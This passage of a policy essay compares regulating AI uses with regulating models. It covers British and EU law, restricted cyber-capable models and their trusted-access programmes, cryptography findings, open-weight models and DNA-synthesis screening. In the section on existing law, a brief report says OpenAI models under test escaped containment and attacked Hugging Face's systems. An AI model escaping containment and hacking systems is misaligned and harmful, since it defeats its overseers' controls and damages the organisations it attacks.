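New York's law covers one use of AI, while Britain and the European Union each tried to cover every use. Britain relied on its existing regulators, and the EU wrote one long statute. Both had trouble with general-purpose models. Before its law passed, the EU added duties for the companies that develop these models. British governments have discussed doing the same since 2024.

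### Britain's existing regulators

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government promised to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology, judging each application by its likely results. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop, for example, would not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps diagnose patients.

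The British government gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The medicines regulator would apply them to diagnostic software and the Financial Conduct Authority to banks. The government proposed no AI statute and no AI regulator. Lind recommends a similar approach for the United States.

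The plan suits a CV screener but not the model inside it. British employers already answer to equality and data-protection law, each of which has a regulator. The medicines regulator can act against a dangerous medical chatbot, but it has no reason to ask whether the model behind it could help someone attack a power company.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI white paper, the British government said that regulators could already enforce some laws against the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. But it acknowledged that these systems had too many possible uses to fit neatly into any one regulator's remit, so some risks might not be covered by any regulator. The government saw a case for binding duties on the few companies developing such systems, but wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

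### The promised frontier bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the plan in vaguer terms. More than two years later, Britain has no such law.

Britain does have the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a company change a model that does badly. They found 44 British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, more than in any other country they studied except Australia. Only 12 are binding, all of them in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026,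 and none of the 12 puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The government sent mixed signals in the autumn of 2026. In September a spokesperson said ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

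That same month ministers proposed a power over developers through a different route, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the amendment would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Its stated aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

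*Guardrails for growth*, a report that Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on November 18, 2026, lists ten gaps in British law. Several concern the period before a model is released: the government has no statutory right to examine it, nobody has to verify the developer's safety claims, and few controls apply to training or to use inside the company. Other gaps include the lack of a duty to report incidents, a power to halt deployment, and adequate safeguards for open-weight models. The committee would keep rules on uses. It recommends combining a duty on developers to prevent harm with targeted rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse, rights for individuals, and an international agreement.

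On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow frontier AI. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). His reason was that companies develop these models first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

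Reynolds has a point about Britain's bargaining power. The EU has had duties for model developers since 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice instead of leaving. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain. His argument is weaker against most of the committee's proposals. A duty to report incidents need not slow research, and a company would be less likely to give up a market to avoid it.

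### Intended purpose

The European Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021. The proposal borrowed the method of EU product-safety law, which regulates a product according to what its maker says it is for. It called this the "intended purpose" and defined it as the use the provider intends for a system, including the setting and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.

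The Commission sorted intended purposes into four tiers:

- **Prohibited:** a few practices such as social scoring by public authorities, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places.
- **High-risk:** AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, plus a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Providers would have to meet detailed requirements before selling these systems.
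- **Transparency:** chatbots, which would have to identify themselves as machines, and deepfakes, which would need labels.
- **Minimal risk:** everything else, such as spam filters, with no new duties.

Fry (2025) objects in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that this kind of sorting assumes someone can calculate the risks, when some AI technologies are too uncertain for that. The criticism applies especially to general-purpose models.

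Such a model also had no obvious place in the four tiers. Suppose a software company built a CV screener on one. The model's developer would have had few or no obligations, because the model had no intended purpose on the high-risk list. The software company had given it a listed purpose, so it would have had all the obligations for high-risk systems. These included proving that the training data were relevant and representative, though the company had never seen most of those data. The alternative was to classify the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring. Its developer would then have had to plan for every use on the list, even if most customers only wanted help with their emails.

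### How models entered the Act

In late 2021 the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, considered leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose. But under the position it adopted on December 6, 2022, the provider of a general-purpose system that could be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements. The Commission would decide later how to adapt them. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect that customers would ignore the exclusion.

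The Council was still working with intended purpose, and had only stretched it to cover possible purposes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a text that dropped intended purpose as the basis for regulating "foundation models" and set separate duties for their developers. Whatever people used a model for, its developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test the model throughout its development, and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

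That April, the AI Now Institute, a research group, had made the case for model duties in a brief signed by more than 50 experts and organisations. The signatories argued that problems such as biased training data arise during development, where companies that build on the model can neither see nor fix them, and then spread into many products. They also objected that the Council's exemption would let a large developer use a standard disclaimer to pass its responsibilities to smaller customers.

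OpenAI had argued the opposite in a 2022 paper to EU officials, which Time magazine later published. The company said its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned in an open letter that heavy regulation of foundation models would drive innovative firms out of Europe.

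The most serious resistance came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risks lay in how AI was used rather than in the technology, and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to compete with American developers, and Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister.

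But the three governments also wanted developers to publish "model cards", which describe what a model can do and where it fails. This was a large concession, because if all the risk lay in applications, product builders would not need information that only the developer has. Both sides accepted that developers should disclose something, so the dispute was over penalties and safety testing.

Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. Under it, all developers of general-purpose models would have to provide information, but only those with the most capable models would also have to test for and reduce severe risks. The deal included penalties, which the three governments had opposed, but let companies use a code of practice to show that they complied.

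### The final structure

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It keeps the four tiers for uses and adds a separate chapter for models. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, tell product builders what the model can and can't do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers who release their models openly under a free licence are excused from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

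A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.

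Model developers' duty to inform product builders makes the rules on uses workable. It partly substitutes for the stability that appliance makers get from a steady voltage, though the Act doesn't require a model to stay the same from month to month. The duties for systemic risk address harms that no rule on a listed use would catch, such as help with making a biological weapon.

The Act covers those systemic risks only briefly, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The EU's 2026 amendments state that such codes have "limited legal effect", and Schwab and colleagues point out that the most detailed rules for models in their survey therefore bind only the companies that signed. A company that didn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can show its compliance in another way.

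### One model as a chatbot and a CV screener

Suppose a developer trains a model with systemic risk and offers it to the public as a chatbot. Another software company pays for access to the model, builds a CV screener on it and sells the screener to an employer in Lyon.

| Company | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the model | Documentation, information for product builders, copyright policy, training summary, safety testing, incident reports | Since August 2, 2025; the Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
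| Developer, for the chatbot | Tell people they are talking to a machine; mark generated content so that software can detect it | Since August 2, 2026; marking since December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale in August |
| Software company, for the screener | Manage risks, check data, keep records, write instructions, design for human oversight, assess compliance and register the system | From December 2, 2027 |
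| Employer | Follow the instructions, appoint a competent person to oversee the screener, keep its logs, inform staff representatives and applicants | From December 2, 2027 |

The developer has to meet the duties for models only once, however many products its customers build, and it takes on no extra duties when one of those products is for hiring. The software company doesn't become a model developer by building on the model. Commission guidelines say that even fine-tuning makes it one only if the extra training is very large. But the company must show that the screener works properly for its stated purpose. For hiring systems, it makes that assessment itself, without an outside inspector.

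The AI Office supervises the chatbot because the same company made both the chatbot and the model. French authorities supervise the screener and the employer. If the developer sold its own CV screener, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but French authorities would still supervise the employer.

The scheme works less well if the employer doesn't use the software company, and a recruiter instead pastes 200 CVs into the ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot's stated purpose is general assistance, and under the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. On a strict reading, the employer would then have all the duties in the third row of the table as well as those in the fourth. Few employers could meet those duties, and many wouldn't know they had them. An authority could fine the employer, but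 it would first have to find out what the recruiter had typed.

### Why the rules on uses are late

The rules in the third and fourth rows of the table were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. It postpones the duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The postponed uses include employment, according to the National Law Review. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, has until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models and the existing prohibitions were not postponed.

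The official reasons are practical. The high-risk requirements are general, so companies need technical standards to tell them, for instance, how accurate a hiring system has to be and how to measure it. Those standards were late, many governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules, and complying without either cost more than expected. Politics contributed too. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the amendments as part of a campaign to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive.

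A company that has lawfully sold a high-risk system before the new date can generally keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives a software company a reason to launch its CV screener before December 2027, although most software changes often enough that the exemption may not last.

The Commission designed the EU's original law entirely around uses, but in December 2026 it can enforce the duties for models while most duties for high-risk uses don't yet apply. The most likely explanation is that the high-risk duties involve far more parties. Many thousands of companies in very different fields have to follow them and authorities in 27 countries have to enforce them, whereas the heaviest model duties involve a small group of developers and one supervisor in Brussels. The difficulty isn't unique to Europe, since Colorado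 also postponed its broad law on high-risk uses and then replaced it.

This is evidence about which rules are easier to introduce, not about which protect people better. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of fines has made any model safer. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

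### A ban that goes beyond intended purpose

From December 2026, the same amendments prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The obvious targets are "nudification" apps, whose makers advertise them for this purpose.

The ban also covers systems that weren't intended to make such images. A company may not sell an image generator that users could foreseeably and repeatedly use to make them unless it has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The preamble mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Companies may still develop the technical ability to make such images. A business that uses the generator for advertising doesn't break the rule, even if the generator's safeguards are poor.

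This combines both approaches. Legislators named one harmful use, as in a use-level rule, but gave the duty to prevent it to the company selling the system, because the people who misuse it are often anonymous. The rule works without a general measure of model capability, but it depends on a precise description of the forbidden result. The preamble needs a very long paragraph to separate banned images from cartoons, medical images and clothing try-on apps, and "dangerous software advice" would be much harder to define as precisely.

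### Governing models built elsewhere

Few countries host a company that trains frontier models. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions that don't, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. By July 30, 2026, they had found 382 provisions, only 22% of them in binding law.

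Most of these governments regulate uses. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a particular use, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires developers to report serious AI incidents.

South Korea comes closest to the EU. Its AI law, which has a higher compute threshold and adds two further conditions, requires companies to assess and manage risks. A model could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe and fall outside Korea's strictest category. (The survey is inconsistent about whether Korea also has a binding duty to test models: the abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU does, but a later passage counts a Korean article as one.)

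Elsewhere, governments rely on organisations they already supervise. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has published AI guidance for the banks it licenses. The guidance isn't formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Japan's government sets testing requirements for the AI it buys, and a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". So a count of binding laws understates how much pressure some governments can apply.

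These arrangements also have the same limits as the older rules. A bank may have to report fraud, data breaches and service interruptions, but it might not have to report a serious AI failure that causes none of these.

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose work the survey discusses, thinks governments without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people deploy AI, because they probably can't constrain American companies. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these governments already do this. They also report a disagreement over whether the EU can set rules for everyone else, as it did with data protection. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. The other is that the code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Each view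 seems right about different duties. A developer can easily limit paperwork to Europe, but a model trained more carefully for European customers will probably be safer elsewhere too.

The survey is tilted towards the EU because it drew its categories partly from the AI Act. It also excluded military and national-security law and studied what the rules say, not whether anyone follows them. Its clearest finding, which doesn't depend on how the EU ranks, is that no jurisdiction has a body responsible for combining incident reports. Every incident-reporting duty covers only one organisation's own model, product or service. If the same model failed in a hundred hospitals and banks across several countries, each might file a correct report and nobody would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

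## Models that find software flaws: the same skill for defence and attack

British and European legislators had trouble with models that have no particular purpose. Computer security is a harder case, because even a narrowly described task, finding flaws in software, can serve both defence and attack. A hospital's technicians and the criminals who want to extort money from it can send a model the same request.

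A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets somebody make it do what its makers never intended, such as hand over patients' records. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. People who repair flaws and people who exploit them both start by reading the program, looking for a mistake and checking that it is real. Defenders often write exploits too, because software makers get many false alarms and take a report more seriously if it comes with a demonstration. Some companies hire testers to break into their networks and explain how they did it. The work differs only at the end, when a defender repairs the flaw or an attacker uses it on somebody else's machine, and the model may not be involved in that step.

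Criminal law separates legal from illegal use at that last step. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits many kinds of unauthorised access to computers, so an action that is legal on a machine whose owner has agreed to it can be a crime on a machine whose owner hasn't. A court can ask the owner afterwards whether they gave permission, but the company running the model sees only the user's text and usually can't tell.

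A rule that allows defence and forbids attack therefore needs an indirect way to judge a user's purpose. It can rely on what users say, though attackers can lie, or on who they are, which somebody has to check. The software being examined is sometimes a clue, but much of the world's important software is open source, so anyone may read its code for any reason.

According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's access programme, Anthropic blocks everyone from work with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). It also blocks "dual-use" work, which has clear defensive applications but could help an attacker, unless it has verified the user. A rule based on purpose can handle ransomware, but finding and testing flaws is mostly dual-use.

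### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied this kind of restriction to an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not make the new general-purpose model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

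One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic's model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic had an interest in advertising its model's skill, but the maintainers of all three programs have since fixed these flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

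Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon to people who would not use them safely, and wanted critical software to be repaired before then. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

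Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), these included power, water and healthcare companies, and reportedly NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

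Despite the restriction, people without permission reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor. The programme included some 200 organisations, each with its own staff and contractors, so Anthropic had to rely on many people it had not vetted itself.

The strict restrictions did not last long. On June 9, two months after the announcement, Anthropic said it would publicly release Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. In October it opened a three-tier programme in which security professionals can apply for reduced blocking on its most capable models, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

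By then the restricted and public products could be the same model. Liu explains in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Mythos 5.1 is identical to Fable 5.1 except that its safeguards are looser for vetted users. A law based only on the trained model's capability would treat the two alike, even though they differ in the filtering around the model and in who holds the account.

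### Access for verified users

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that on April 30 the company restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders. In September OpenAI said its much stronger Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release Astra broadly but initially limit its most powerful security capabilities to trusted testers.

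Anthropic at first gave its model only to a small group of organisations it had picked, whereas OpenAI already had a programme that individual professionals could join. Both companies now release models widely, block the riskiest requests, and remove some of the blocks for people who prove who they are.

Verification lets honest professionals work, and it lets the company keep records and identify whom to pursue if something goes wrong. Anthropic's earlier description of the programme said members had to let the company retain their data, which some business customers otherwise refuse. But an identity check can't establish what someone will do next, and it can be quick. AppSec Santa describes a request blocked in the morning and an approval that afternoon, which is convenient for defenders but suggests that the check was fairly light.

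Anthropic and OpenAI designed these controls themselves and can change them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm without access may lose business to one that has it, and a hospital abroad may depend on a US company's decision. Legislators could turn the arrangement into law by requiring developers to test for this capability and verify anyone who wants full use of it. Such a law would mix the two approaches by using capability to determine which models need controls and the user's identity to determine who gets full access.

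The US government may already have more influence over these decisions than the public record shows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know. The article also says the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but it doesn't name them or say what legal power the government used, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the companies' restrictions are.

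### The cryptography findings

The owner of a program can usually repair a flaw in it. But a flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, can affect every product that uses the same method, and the method may have to be replaced in all of them. Replacing it doesn't protect messages encrypted earlier, because someone who recorded them may still be able to read them.

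Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such findings in July. Researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work. The world is replacing older cryptographic methods with "post-quantum" ones, meant to withstand quantum computers, and needs to know which candidates are sound.

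The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On December 2, 2026, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". These statements seem to conflict, but both could be true. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

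In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to the details, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses don't affect the federal post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

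The statement did not mention a pause in research, although the press had reported that the NSA asked for one. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei is less sure that all three did.

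The same sources say the NSA is considering three further measures. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The United States last tried anything as strict in the 1990s, when it attempted to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

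Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but distinguishes it from holding back discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If fewer people are allowed to try, weak methods stay in use longer. Nor, in her view, can anyone assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses.)

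The companies cite her argument with approval in their statement, though according to Reuters both had already paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption is a special case in which the government is right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees the results.

Goldwasser's argument is convincing against a long pause. If other developers are only months behind, they will probably find the same weaknesses whether or not the American companies stop. A short pause is easier to defend if organisations use the time to replace their cryptography, but most can't do that in a few months. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of engineers and advance knowledge of the problem, don't expect to finish before 2027.

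Rules on use would have done little here. The developers' own researchers found the weaknesses while working lawfully on models that had no customers, and the danger came from what they learned. A duty to report such findings to the government would have applied to them, and both companies say they reported their findings anyway.

### Open-weight models and the value of a few months

All these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once the weights (the model's parameters) are public, no accountable party controls how the model is used, and users can remove the training that makes it refuse. Some models rarely refuse even without this change. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive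 hacking tasks it received.

The protection from restricting closed models therefore lasts only until open-weight models catch up. Estimates of the gap vary:

- On hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The British institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.
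- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap on hacking at six to seven months in October 2026.
- On general benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

Open-weight models may look closer to closed models on general benchmarks partly because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Estimates that measure hacking skill directly are a better guide to the gap in that skill than general benchmarks.

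Adding Epoch's average gap of six to seven months to the date of the Mythos Preview announcement gives October or early November 2026. This is only a rough projection, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's previous best model, and an average doesn't show when a particular model will be matched. But it gives an idea of how long a company can hope to keep such a capability scarce.

Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a software maker needs two months to find its worst flaws with a restricted model and three months to repair them, and its customers take another six weeks to install the repairs. That adds up to six and a half months, just within Epoch's estimate for hacking. If the gap is four months, the low end of AISI's range, attackers have a comparable tool two and a half months before customers have installed the repairs. Early access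 gives selected defenders extra time at the start. The Glasswing partners, for example, had two months with Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced a public version.

Installing the repairs may be the hardest part to speed up. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that much real-world harm comes from flaws that have already been disclosed and repaired, because many machines have not received the repair. The repair also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital scanner may run old software for years, so the gap between closed and open-weight models helps the browser's users much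 more than it helps the hospital.

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter in August warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies named hospitals and water-treatment plants among the likely targets. Some signatories sell the tools that defenders would buy, but the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a similar call to action in June.

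The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and each one they repaired before attackers had a tool similar to Mythos was a gain from restricting it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that progress in open-weight models has settled the argument over the restriction. But if nobody had used the restriction to make repairs, it would only have postponed the attacks.

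A model-level rule could require developers to test a model's hacking ability before publishing its weights, since they can't recall the copies afterwards. But an American ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would not bind the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI found to be only four to seven months behind. Unless China adopted a similar rule, the ban would mainly deprive Americans of a domestic alternative.

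### Existing law and the tools defenders need

Hacking is already illegal, whatever tool the hacker uses. Perault suggests spending more on enforcing existing laws, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. This is sensible and requires no new rule about models. It would help most against criminals whom the police can identify and arrest, and less against a foreign gang or an intelligence service. Cheap automated attacks could also increase the number of cases faster than governments can train prosecutors.

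Restrictions on models can also hinder the people they are supposed to protect. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems by OpenAI models under test, it first tried commercial American models. It had to give them large amounts of the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports Hugging Face's complaint that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers.

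A strict ban on open-weight models with hacking skills would have removed that option. Better verification might have made it unnecessary, but only if Hugging Face had obtained approval beforehand, because a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved. Developers could reduce the problem by verifying hospitals, utilities and software maintainers in advance. Smaller organisations would still be at a disadvantage, because they often don't know they need such access until something goes wrong.

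The case is good evidence that blunt safeguards can obstruct defence, but weaker evidence for unrestricted release, because attackers can also use the same open-weight model without waiting for approval. Which side gains more probably depends on the target. A large software company can use a model to search its own code every night and fix the flaws it finds. A small hospital has few programmers and can't repair a scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports, so making flaws easier to find mostly helps attackers.

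The most useful rules for the hospital may be general security requirements rather than AI regulation. A government could require manufacturers to supply security updates for as long as their equipment is normally in use, and require hospitals to install them promptly or disconnect machines that can no longer be updated. These duties would apply whether an attacker used a closed model, an open-weight model or no AI.

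## Biological misuse: control at the gene-synthesis order

A hacker can carry out an attack entirely on computers, but someone making a biological weapon also needs physical materials. The best argument against model-level rules is therefore that a government can control a physical step in making the weapon instead of regulating the models.

Most proposals would place the control at the purchase of synthetic DNA. Biologists send a DNA sequence to a company, which makes it and delivers it in a vial within days (Microsoft, *The Paraphrase Project*). In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) call synthesis a "choke point" in protein engineering with AI, because a digital design does nothing until someone makes the DNA for it.

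The sale of DNA meets most of the five conditions for a use-level rule. Legislators can name it, the seller is a business with an address and records, and the harm comes after the sale. The order often shows whether there is reason for concern, whereas a request to find software flaws seldom does. The sale meets the fifth condition least well, because each company sees only its own orders.

### How companies screen orders

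Companies that screen orders make two checks, starting with the sequence. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", mostly from known pathogens and toxins, and flags it if the closest match is one of these. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a test that is meant to rule out danger but in practice rules out only known hazards and their close variants. The software also flags some harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism.

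The second check is on the customer. US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that companies verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer.

For years this screening was voluntary, and its quality is disputed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill disguised orders related to a regulated virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening. The consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This reply is fair, since established scientists are supposed to pass a customer check,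 but it also means that protection in those cases depended almost entirely on who the buyer was rather than on the sequence ordered.

### Which governments require it

Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. These measures differ considerably in force. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, for example, while the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025.

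The United States went from advising screening to partly requiring it on November 5, 2026, when the White House issued a national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

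It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST checks. The American fuse holders of 1940 similarly built the safeguard into the equipment.

As with the fuse holders, the rule doesn't apply to equipment already installed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in Science, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University on the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange these machines but doesn't require it. Germany, by contrast, ordered the retrofit of its solar inverters.

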